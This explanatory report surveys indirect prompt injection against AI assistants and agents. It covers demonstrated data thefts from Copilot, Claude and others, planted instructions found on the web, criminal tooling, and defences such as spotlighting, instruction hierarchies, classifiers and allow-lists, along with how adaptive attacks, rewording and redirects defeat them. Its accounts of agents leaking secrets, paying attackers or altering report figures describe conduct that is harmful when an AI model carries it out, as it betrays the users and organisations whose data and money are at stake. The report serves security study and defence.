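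| Superhuman, January 2026 | Email | Other emails | Google Forms | Yes | Fix in January 2026 |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Material that Claude read | Files open to Claude | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Yes | None mentioned at publication |
| Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Material that the agent read | OneDrive files | Images in a message to the user | No | None mentioned at publication |
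| ReLeak: images, December 2026 | Email | Data open to the user | Image, forwarded by Bing | Yes | Fix on 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: generated files, December 2026 | Email | Data open to the user | Link contacted by Microsoft's servers | No | Fix on 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak: code, December 2026 | Email | Data open to the user | Direct connection from the sandbox | No | Fix on 17 September 2026 |

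## Are criminals using it, and how do companies respond to reports?

Nearly all the thefts described so far were demonstrations in which researchers attacked accounts they controlled. A demonstration proves that an attack works on a real product, but not that any criminal has tried it. Searches of web pages and mail can turn up instructions that strangers have planted, which are evidence of attempts. Confirming a theft requires evidence from a victim or from the company that runs the assistant.

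Writers on the subject often blur these distinctions. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) write in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that "real-world incidents confirm the threat" and give EchoLeak as their example. But EchoLeak and ReLeak were both demonstrations with no known victims. The evidence from 2026 shows many attempts to manipulate AI systems, but few aimed to steal private data.

### What searches of the web and email found

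In April 2026, Google reported searching Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages each. Google's researchers looked for phrases that often appear in planted instructions, had Gemini judge whether each passage seemed out of place, and checked the remaining passages by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the first matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

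Most of the genuine cases were mild. Some website owners played pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or leave their site alone. A few pages told an AI agent to delete the user's files. Google found only a "small number" of attempts to steal data. These were crude, and the one it gave as an example appeared to be a website owner's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced instructions that security researchers had published in 2025.

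The number of pages Google classified as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated. Google did not give the underlying counts, so the increase may be only a few pages.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 11,700 pages, or roughly one address in 100,000. Most of the planted text came from a few templates. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, the highest rate of following the instructions was 8%, among smaller models reading pages as plain text. Even a low rate matters, because a page costs little to keep online and many agents may read it.

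*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes more serious aims. The team found pages that tried to make AI agents buy subscriptions, destroy databases or approve a scam advertisement, and it lists an attempt to extract a company's contact data. Unit 42 concludes that criminals are "actively" using the method. Its examples show that attempts are being made, but the report ranks them by the attacker's intent, so a crude instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working advertisement checker.

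The security company Forcepoint found ten planted instructions on live websites. According to OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, their purposes included fraud, destruction and the theft of API keys, which identify programs to online services.

In July, Zscaler, another security company, described two campaigns aimed at AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that one website posed as the documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the real one. In Zscaler's tests, 4 of 26 models made the $3 payment. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the first site requested. That site was also designed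 to cheat human developers, who may have sent the money.

Microsoft (2026) examined email and found companies using links to advertise through AI assistants. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and some had sent similar links by email. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft wrote that every case involved a real business, "not hackers or scammers", and one of them sold security products. These instructions arrived through a link the user clicked rather than in a document.

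| Who looked (2026) | Where | What they found | Attempts to steal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | Links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic | 50 prompts from 31 companies | None |
| Unit 42, March | Palo Alto Networks' web monitoring | Many aims, from pranks to destruction | At least one example |
| Google, April | Common Crawl | Mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to deter AI agents | A "small number" |
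| Forcepoint, April | Live websites | 10 planted instructions | Theft of API keys among the aims |
| Khodayari and colleagues, May | 1.2 billion web addresses | 15,300 planted instructions | Not among the main aims listed |
| Zscaler, July | Malicious websites | 2 campaigns | None |

### Criminals' own uses

Criminals have shown more interest in the method than the web searches alone suggest. In late July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that people on closed criminal forums had gone from discussing indirect prompt injection to developing and selling tools for it (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month and says the tools plant instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Researchers have used the same kinds of material to attack office assistants. But an advertisement doesn't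 show that a tool works or that anyone has used it to steal data.

Some criminals have planted instructions to get past security software. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) describes fraudulent emails with hidden text meant to confuse the AI systems that companies use to sort suspicious messages. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers found similar text in a program that steals data from Mac computers. The text was meant to mislead AI tools that examine malware, while the program stole data by ordinary means.

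There has also been at least one large theft of money. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) reports that someone used a message on the social network X to trick the chatbot Grok and a trading bot, Bankrbot, into transferring tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker took no private data.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Binance's *Security Incident Update* put the total impact at around $6.3 billion. One of the company's own AI tools played a part, as The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* pointed out. Nothing in Binance's fuller account of 3 November indicates that the hackers used prompt injection. If they had, this would be by far the largest known theft by that method.

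Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out the sequence:

1. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets downloaded a malicious copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer and colleagues did.
2. In September, the attackers held fake job interviews with a second engineer, who downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer.
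3. On 20 October, they used that computer to reach Binance's internal AI tool, and used the tool to break into the computers of the first engineer and a third.
4. On 29 October, they used the first engineer's credentials to start the program that sent out the cryptocurrency.

The attackers already controlled an employee's computer when they reached the AI tool, so they could presumably give it orders as that employee without hiding instructions in something it would read. Binance doesn't describe any document or message containing hidden instructions. It also doesn't explain how the tool let the attackers into the other computers, so planted text remains possible at that step, but there is no evidence for it. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

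### Would an assistant find the planted document?

Many assistants score every available document on how closely its meaning matches the user's question, then give the model only the few that score highest. Earlier experiments often skipped this step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when that email was the attacker's.

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested whether a search would retrieve an ordinary planted instruction added to 11 standard collections of documents, including news, financial and scientific texts. When they asked natural questions, it never did. That makes sense because an order to send out a file has little to do with a question about travel expenses, for example, so genuine documents about expenses score higher.

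The result reversed when the researchers prepared the text to match a particular question. The search then retrieved it almost every time, with all eight of the scoring models they tried. In one complete test, a single email led OpenAI's GPT-4o to send out the keys to a user's servers in more than 80% of attempts. GPT-4o is now an old model, so this figure is weak evidence of how often current assistants would obey. But the retrieval results don't depend on which model writes the answer.

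An attacker still has to guess roughly what the victim will ask, and commercial products may search differently from the test systems. But the study fits what researchers saw in Gemini and Copilot, which retrieved planted text written to suit the user's likely questions. A careful attacker therefore has a good chance of getting planted text retrieved, though careless attempts will probably fail.

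### Repairs, rewards, public numbers and "known issues"

Responses to reports of these flaws can vary widely, even within one company. Google fixed the flaw in Bard within about a month, but it closed other reports as intended behavior. It now has a reward programme for flaws in its AI products, which encourages people to report them privately but doesn't oblige the company to tell the public anything.

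Some flaws get a number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that customers and researchers can look them up and be sure they mean the same flaw. EchoLeak has one, as do the flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that Rehberger describes in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, including a way to plant lasting instructions in the assistant's memory and steal data. Rehberger had reported them the year before, and Microsoft assigned the number CVE-2026-24299 and fixed them.

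Other companies call the problem a "known issue", as Google did with Antigravity and the maker of Cursor did with Zenity's attack. This is partly reasonable, because every current model can fall for planted instructions, and the company may learn nothing new about its model from one more example. But a report usually also identifies a specific route for sending data out, such as a public logging site on an allow-list, and the company can close that route without solving the general problem.

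A flaw is harder to repair when the attack doesn't send data out. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot in Word that the researcher Håkon Måløy reported to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. When someone drafts a report with Copilot and includes an outside document that contains a planted instruction, Copilot changes figures in the report and copies the instruction into it. A colleague who later reuses the report can set off the attack again. In the demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

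The press called this a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* points out that it can't spread on its own, because each new copy is made only when someone uses an affected document with Copilot. The attack falsifies documents rather than stealing data.

Måløy gave Microsoft 90 days before publication, then extended the period twice, to 144 days. Microsoft confirmed the behavior on 31 March. On 3 April it introduced a new editing feature, which stopped the original planted instruction, but six days later Måløy got a different instruction to work. On 14 July, as a second measure, Microsoft upgraded Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy repeated the attack on GPT-5.6, an even newer model.

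In Word, the harm appears in the document the user asked for, so blocking connections to other servers would not prevent it. Microsoft's upgrade therefore relied on the new model being better at ignoring planted text.

The attack still worked when Måløy published on 28 July. He argued that organisations could not protect themselves from a risk they didn't know about, and he described the attack but withheld the text that made it work. Publishing in this way was reasonable after 144 days and two failed repairs. He advised people to check outside documents before giving them to Copilot and to review the results before sharing them, but said customers could not fully solve the problem themselves.

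### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Data theft can be harder to notice than cryptocurrency theft because the victim still has the data. Someone who loses cryptocurrency can see that it is gone and can often trace the transfer in a public ledger. The attacks on Rovo and Copilot showed that the chat may contain no obvious sign of data theft, so many victims would have no reason to investigate.

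The searches also covered the wrong places to find these attacks. Common Crawl holds public web pages and leaves out most social media, while many of the attacks on office assistants began with an email or a shared file. Outsiders can't search private mailboxes. Microsoft can examine mail passing through its security products, but in its February study it looked for links meant to influence an assistant's memory, not for instructions hidden in the messages themselves.

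The companies that run assistants have the best evidence of criminal use in their records of what the assistant read and which addresses it contacted, but they rarely publish it. When a company announces that an attack affected no customers, outsiders can't check how far back its records go or what it looked for. A company can also fix a flaw on its own servers without customers learning of it, unless the company issues a public tracking number for the flaw or the researcher publishes an account.

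Public lists of incidents aren't a reliable way to estimate how often these attacks succeed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with summaries that it labels as AI-generated. Its *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that the two campaigns Zscaler described caused "financial losses", but SC Media's report on the attacker's wallet doesn't support this. A count of the monitor's entries would therefore include a loss that nobody had confirmed.

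## Can a model be taught to ignore planted instructions?

AI companies have tried for years to make their models less likely to follow instructions in text written by strangers. They mark such text to distinguish it from the user's, train the model to give it less authority, or have a second program inspect it first. These defences help, and current models ignore most of the crude instructions that worked in 2023. But a model still receives the user's request and a stranger's document in one stream, so the defences make it follow planted instructions less often but can't guarantee that it never will.

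### Measuring how often a model obeys

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts in which the model followed the planted instruction. The rate depends heavily on who wrote the planted text and how many tries the tester allowed, so rates from different tests are seldom comparable.

Many researchers use a test called AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates four workplaces: an office account with mail and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each workplace has its own ordinary requests and attacker's goals, and the test pairs every request with every goal. The office account, for example, has 40 requests and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all.

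A case runs like this:

1. The test software places a planted instruction where an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email in the simulated inbox.
2. The assistant receives the user's request and starts calling tools, and one of them returns the planted instruction.
3. When the assistant has finished, ordinary program code inspects the simulated accounts. It checks whether the assistant did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's, for instance by sending an email to the attacker's address.

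Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction that worked on the assistant might also work on the judge.

In 2024 the best assistants carried out planted instructions in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector for such instructions cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often accepted the attacker's task and then failed to complete it, so a low rate can reflect a lack of ability rather than resistance to attack. AgentDojo can test whether a model is able to do the attacker's task at all by presenting that task as an ordinary user request (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

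### Marking the stranger's text

In 2024 Microsoft researchers proposed a method that needs no change to the model. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described it in three steps:

1. The assistant's software fetches a document and alters its text in some regular way before adding it to the context.
2. The developer's instructions tell the model about the alteration, and tell it never to obey anything in text that has been altered.
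3. The model reads the instructions and the altered document, and answers the user.

The simplest change, *delimiting*, puts a symbol at the start and end of the document. *Datamarking* puts an unusual character between all the words. *Encoding* rewrites the whole document in a reversible code that a capable model can read without help.

Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and answer with one particular word. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, followed the instruction in more than half of them. Warning it not to take instructions from the document made almost no difference, but delimiting cut the rate by about half. With datamarking, the rate was 3.1% for summarising and 8% for answering questions. Encoding lowered the rates most, to 0% and 1.8%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did its actual task much worse when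 it had to decode the text. The more powerful GPT-4 could mostly still do the task with encoded text.

Making a model say one word is easy to score, but it is very different from making it search a mailbox and send out what it finds. Hines and colleagues warned that an attacker who learned which delimiters a product used could forge them.

Google tested spotlighting on Gemini by inserting a marker every eight characters in the parts of an email that an attacker could write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the markers made the model less likely to act on a planted instruction mainly by breaking up the instruction's tokens, rather than by teaching the model whose text it was reading. This kind of protection may not carry over to planted text that differs from the test examples.

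### Training the model to rank instructions

A developer can also try to change the model itself. OpenAI's *instruction hierarchy* trains it to prioritize text in the order that role tags are meant to convey: the developer's instructions, then the user's, then the model's own earlier output, and last whatever a tool returns.

The ranking is meant to settle conflicts, so a model should still follow instructions from those ranked below the developer when they fit the developer's purpose. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that a developer has set up to sell cars. It should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but refuse if the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

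Wallace and colleagues needed training examples of both kinds. For the compatible kind, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into its parts, and gave the parts to the model at different ranks. They then trained the model to write the same poem it would have written for the undivided request. For planted instructions on web pages, they worked as follows:

1. They took existing examples of a model answering a question correctly from search results.
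2. A second language model inserted instructions into the results. The researchers rewarded this model when its instructions confused the first one, so it got better at writing them.
3. They trained the first model to give its original answer, as if the inserted text were not there.

After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks better on every main test, with a gain of up to 63% on one of them. It also resisted planted instructions returned by other tools, although the training had covered only web browsing. This suggests the model had learned something more general than a list of bad phrases. The training also made it refuse some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

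Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction in web pages and other tool results as hostile. This rules out legitimate requests, such as asking the model to follow a setup guide. They listed this among the things to refine, and acknowledged that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

*Structured-query training* is the stricter approach. StruQ, a system from 2024, gives the model one slot for instructions and another for data, and trains it to ignore every instruction in the data slot. A related method, SecAlign, uses pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that ignores a planted instruction over the one that obeys it. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, cite reported attack success rates of under 2% against StruQ and near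 zero against SecAlign. StruQ's two slots resemble the "parameterised prompts" that Willison had hoped for, but their separation depends only on the model's training.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks, up from three or four in earlier published methods. It also gives more weight to serious violations, so a web page that overrides the platform's safety rules matters more than a minor conflict between neighbouring ranks. The paper borrows from older security systems, in which a program with low clearance may not change anything above its level.

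Ranking instructions by source makes the source labels more valuable to forge. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust the developer's label will give more weight to any text that carries it. If the assistant's software mislabels an attacker's text, or the text successfully imitates a label, the training makes the model more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The developer therefore has to label all text correctly, including text that passes through several tools before it reaches the model.

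### Screening documents with a second program

A *classifier* inspects what goes into the assistant's model without changing the model itself. The software passes each fetched document to a smaller model, trained on examples of planted instructions and ordinary text, which scores how suspicious the document is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the document or stops the task. Otherwise, the assistant reads the document as usual.

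Classifiers are popular because a company can add one to an existing product. The threshold is hard to set because a strict one blocks the many legitimate work emails that contain instructions, while a lax one lets more attacks through. The EchoLeak researchers got past the classifier protecting Microsoft's Copilot with an email that read like ordinary guidance to an employee.

OpenAI argued in March 2026 that this is becoming the normal case. Early planted instructions were blunt commands, which newer models are better at ignoring. The most effective ones now resemble *social engineering*, or manipulating people with a plausible story. OpenAI's example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported. The planted text was in an email made to look like a routine follow-up about a company's restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research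 that day's emails for information about their process for new employees.

A classifier that reads such an email has to decide whether its claims are true, for example whether the company authorised the assistant to handle staff records. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says classifiers don't usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind. It concludes, as a company would about its human staff, that some attempts will succeed and that it should limit what they can achieve. OpenAI also says most attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and it has a separate check on outgoing web addresses for the rest.

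The comparison with lying is persuasive, but it may make detection sound more hopeless than it is. In *The Framing Gap* (August 2026), Rahman and Kim gave a detector a set of disguised planted instructions that had fooled GPT-4o. The detector flagged all of them and raised no false alarms. Asking a model whether a page contains an attack evidently produces a different result from giving it the same page in the middle of a task. But Rahman and Kim had written those pages to fool the assistant, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

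### The same theft in other words

Two studies of data theft suggest that when a model refuses a planted instruction, it may be reacting more to how the request sounds than to where it came from.

Alizadeh and colleagues used AgentDojo's simulated bank, where an assistant helps a customer with 16 tasks such as paying bills. Their planted instruction told the assistant to email the customer's personal details to an attacker. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Most of the models followed the instruction about 20% of the time, and Llama 4 followed it about 40% of the time.

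The results behind these averages varied widely with the kind of data requested. When the instruction asked only for the customer's password, every model except Llama 4 refused every time. When it asked for other details, such as an account balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed in 93% of cases. Claude had evidently learned to protect passwords, but it did not treat every planted instruction as illegitimate. Models sometimes revealed the password when the instruction also asked for other details. With one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in three of 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama 4 in two (12.5%).

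In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average rate was about 15%. The models were most vulnerable when the user's own task involved extracting data or authorising something, perhaps because the theft looked like part of the job. Some of AgentDojo's ready-made defences stopped every leak in the 16 original tasks, but none did in the larger set, and most made the assistant worse at the customer's tasks. The planted wording was fixed and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

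Rahman and Kim studied how the wording of a planted instruction affects whether a model follows it. They gave an assistant a made-up secret and a rule against disclosing it, then asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to send the secret out. The assistant's tools were dummies that only recorded its attempted actions. Across ten types of bluntly worded attack, the small model Llama 3.1 followed the instruction in 19.5% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 10% and GPT-4o in none. GPT-4o's result doesn't establish that it is safe, because these attacks were all bluntly worded.

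Some reworded requests made sending the secret look like a routine technical step, though the secret and the forbidden destination were the same. GPT-4o obeyed these requests in 40% of trials overall, and in every trial of the two most effective versions. GPT-4o mini obeyed in 62.5%. Five of the six models in the study obeyed the reworded requests more often than the blunt ones.

Five paraphrases of one effective version had success rates from 0% to 100%, averaging 52%. An attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. Inventing a new approach was much harder. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 pages based on new ideas, and none worked in any of the 130 trials. So rewording a page that works takes little effort, but finding the first one may take much more.

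They also ran the test without the rule against disclosing the secret. GPT-4o followed the reworded requests in 31.9% of trials with the rule and 38.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model had apparently failed to identify the step as a disclosure, rather than being persuaded to override the rule. A broader rule that forbade sending the secret in any form brought the rate down to 0%, but the rate rose to 48.8% when the researchers replaced the catch-all phrase with a list of specific behaviors.

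A model trained with SecAlign to ignore planted instructions still leaked data in 32.5% of trials when it had tools to use. But when Rahman and Kim tried the attack on the ChatGPT product instead of the GPT-4o model alone, it failed in all 48 valid trials. They could not tell which of the product's safeguards was responsible. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study is better evidence about how to test models than about how often the newest ones fail.

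### When the attacker knows the defence

Developers usually test a defence against a collection of known attacks, but a real attacker can look at what the defence does and try something else. Security researchers call a test that allows this an *adaptive attack*, and they have long regarded it as the only convincing kind of test.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues), by a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. Ten were aimed at prompt injection and two mainly at jailbreaks, and most of their developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The group's attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

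Their automated attacks ran in a loop. A program proposed planted texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to propose more. In one version a language model rewrote the most promising texts, and in another the attacking model learned from its successes. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

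The table covers the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore planted text | 96% |
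| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the method |

By contrast, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign's developers had reported 2%. Many of the texts that beat the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes, which supports OpenAI's point about social engineering. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much more legitimate text. Stacking several classifiers did not solve the problem.

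The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of cases that human competitors also attempted, while at least one competitor succeeded in every case.

These percentages measure success when the attacker could try many texts on each case, not the chance that a single planted document will work. The search against the classifiers also received their confidence scores, which a company would not normally reveal. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Their results refute the claim that these defences stop a determined attacker, but don't show that the defences are useless against everyone else. The researchers acknowledge that classifiers can block unsophisticated attacks.

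A thief has some of the same advantages, since anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant and practise on it, as Rehberger did with Bard.

### How often do recent models obey?

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested the same attack on models from many companies. An assistant with access to a company's documents was asked to summarise a web page, where hidden text instructed it to fetch a secret and send it out through its web tool. The researchers tried each of many variants once. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of cases against Grok 4, 6% against Claude 3 Haiku, 1.4% against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and none against GPT-5 nano. Model size did not explain the ranking, since Grok 4 was a leading model and several much smaller ones did far better. The developer's training probably mattered more, although the attack may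 also fail on a small model such as GPT-5 nano because the model cannot complete a task with several steps.

AI companies now publish their own figures in *system cards*, the reports they issue with new models. Anthropic's card of 5 February 2026 includes results for repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

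Anthropic's later models did much better on a 19-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan, working with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, and the rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic then reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

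TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages and files, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks, in which the hostile text is in the user's own message, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, generated the direct attacks. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones, though the two tests used different attacks.

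| System | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2025 | Fixed attacks by Rall and colleagues | One per variant | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor, 2025 | Adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues | Many | Above 90% |
| Claude, February 2026 card | Anthropic's tests, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | The same | 200 | 57.1% |
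| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| The same | The same | 100 | Near zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% |

The two Gemini rows show how much results depend on the test. They involve different models, but most of the gap between 1.4% and over 90% probably exists because the attacker behind the higher figure could keep adjusting the attack. The result for Mythos Preview is impressive because the test allowed the attacker 100 attempts. Still, most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored near zero on a benchmark, so a new model should be tested against the same kind of attack before anyone relies on its score.

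These figures are also slightly out of date. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic announced a newer model in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The trend in Anthropic's results gives some reason to expect lower rates from newer models.

### What a low rate is worth

Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

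1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. At the average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance after 100 attempts is about 98%.

Real attempts are not independent, as Anthropic's February figures show. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in 86% of cases after ten attempts, but the actual figure after 200 was 78.6%. Apparently the model resisted nearly every attempt in some cases and gave way quickly in others. The formula therefore overstates what an attacker gains by repetition when the model is consistently good at spotting a particular trick. It can also understate the danger, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance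 on the next attempt.

A lower success rate still forces an attacker to make more attempts. At 1%, an attacker needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% they need 693. This matters when each attempt is difficult. To attack one company's assistant, a thief may have to get a document to a particular employee and wait for a question that makes the assistant retrieve it. Sending hundreds of strange emails to the same office would also make the company more likely to notice the attack.

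Making a model less likely to follow planted instructions helps less when attackers can easily make many attempts. An attacker who doesn't care whose data they get can send the same email to 100,000 people. If all the recipients' assistants retrieve it and 0.1% follow its instructions, the attacker gains control of 100 assistants. Practising in a private account also takes little effort, unless the company that runs the assistant watches for people who keep testing planted instructions on their own files.

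Training and screening are therefore worth having against crude attacks, which are most of what researchers have found on the open web, and they make a skilled attacker work harder. But even if only 0.1% of attempts succeed, a company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its mail has to consider how many strangers can write to that mailbox, how often they can try, and what the assistant could send out if an attempt succeeds.

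## Can the data be stopped from leaving?

ChatGPT also relies on ordinary program code to restrict what a fooled model can send out. OpenAI compares this to the cap companies often put on the refunds their support staff can give, because some customers lie and some staff will believe them.

A company can use code to limit how data leaves its AI product. It can refuse to display images from other websites, or allow requests only to certain domains or exact addresses. It can also have the product ask the user before sending anything, or let cautious customers turn off most network features.

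### Telling the model or blocking the request

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared such limits with instructions to the model. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test assistant on Qwen 2.5, a small model whose weights are public, and put a made-up secret key in its context. The user asked the assistant to summarise a web page, which contained an instruction to send the key to the researchers' server. The researchers then checked the server's records to see whether a request had arrived.

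With no defences, requests reached the server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the theft. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server.

Lan and colleagues then tried each defence in 30 runs, using a version of the attack that had always worked.

| Defence | Model tried to contact the server | Request reached the server |
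|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction never to obey web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious-looking addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

With the allow-list in place, the model still tried to send the key in all 30 runs, and the software blocked every attempt. This result was certain in advance, since the researchers had deliberately chosen a server that was not on the list. That certainty makes the allow-list useful, because it would block that request from any model, however closely the model followed a planted instruction.

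The zeros for the filters are weaker evidence. The filter for random-looking strings blocked nothing, because the model never tried to send the key in those runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but it's hard to see how a filter that inspects finished requests could have had that effect. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any address containing certain words. The attacker's address in the paper's examples contains one of them, but a real thief could avoid those words.

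The test also favoured the attacker, because the model was small, its instructions were minimal, and the key was already in its context. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would obey planted instructions.

### Blocking images and listing domains

The simplest defense is to stop the chatbot's page from loading most images, as Microsoft did in May 2023 by changing Bing Chat's content security policy. Rehberger, who had reported the leak, describes the change in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Users who only want text lose little when images are blocked. But blocking images doesn't help when an assistant opens web pages itself, and an assistant that does research has to open many.

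A list of permitted domains limits which pages the assistant can open. Such lists have failed repeatedly because strangers could use a service at a trusted domain. They can also fail because of *redirects*, which are server replies that send the requesting program to a different address. Websites use redirects when a page has moved, for example, or to count clicks. If the assistant's software checks only the first address, a request can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's server.

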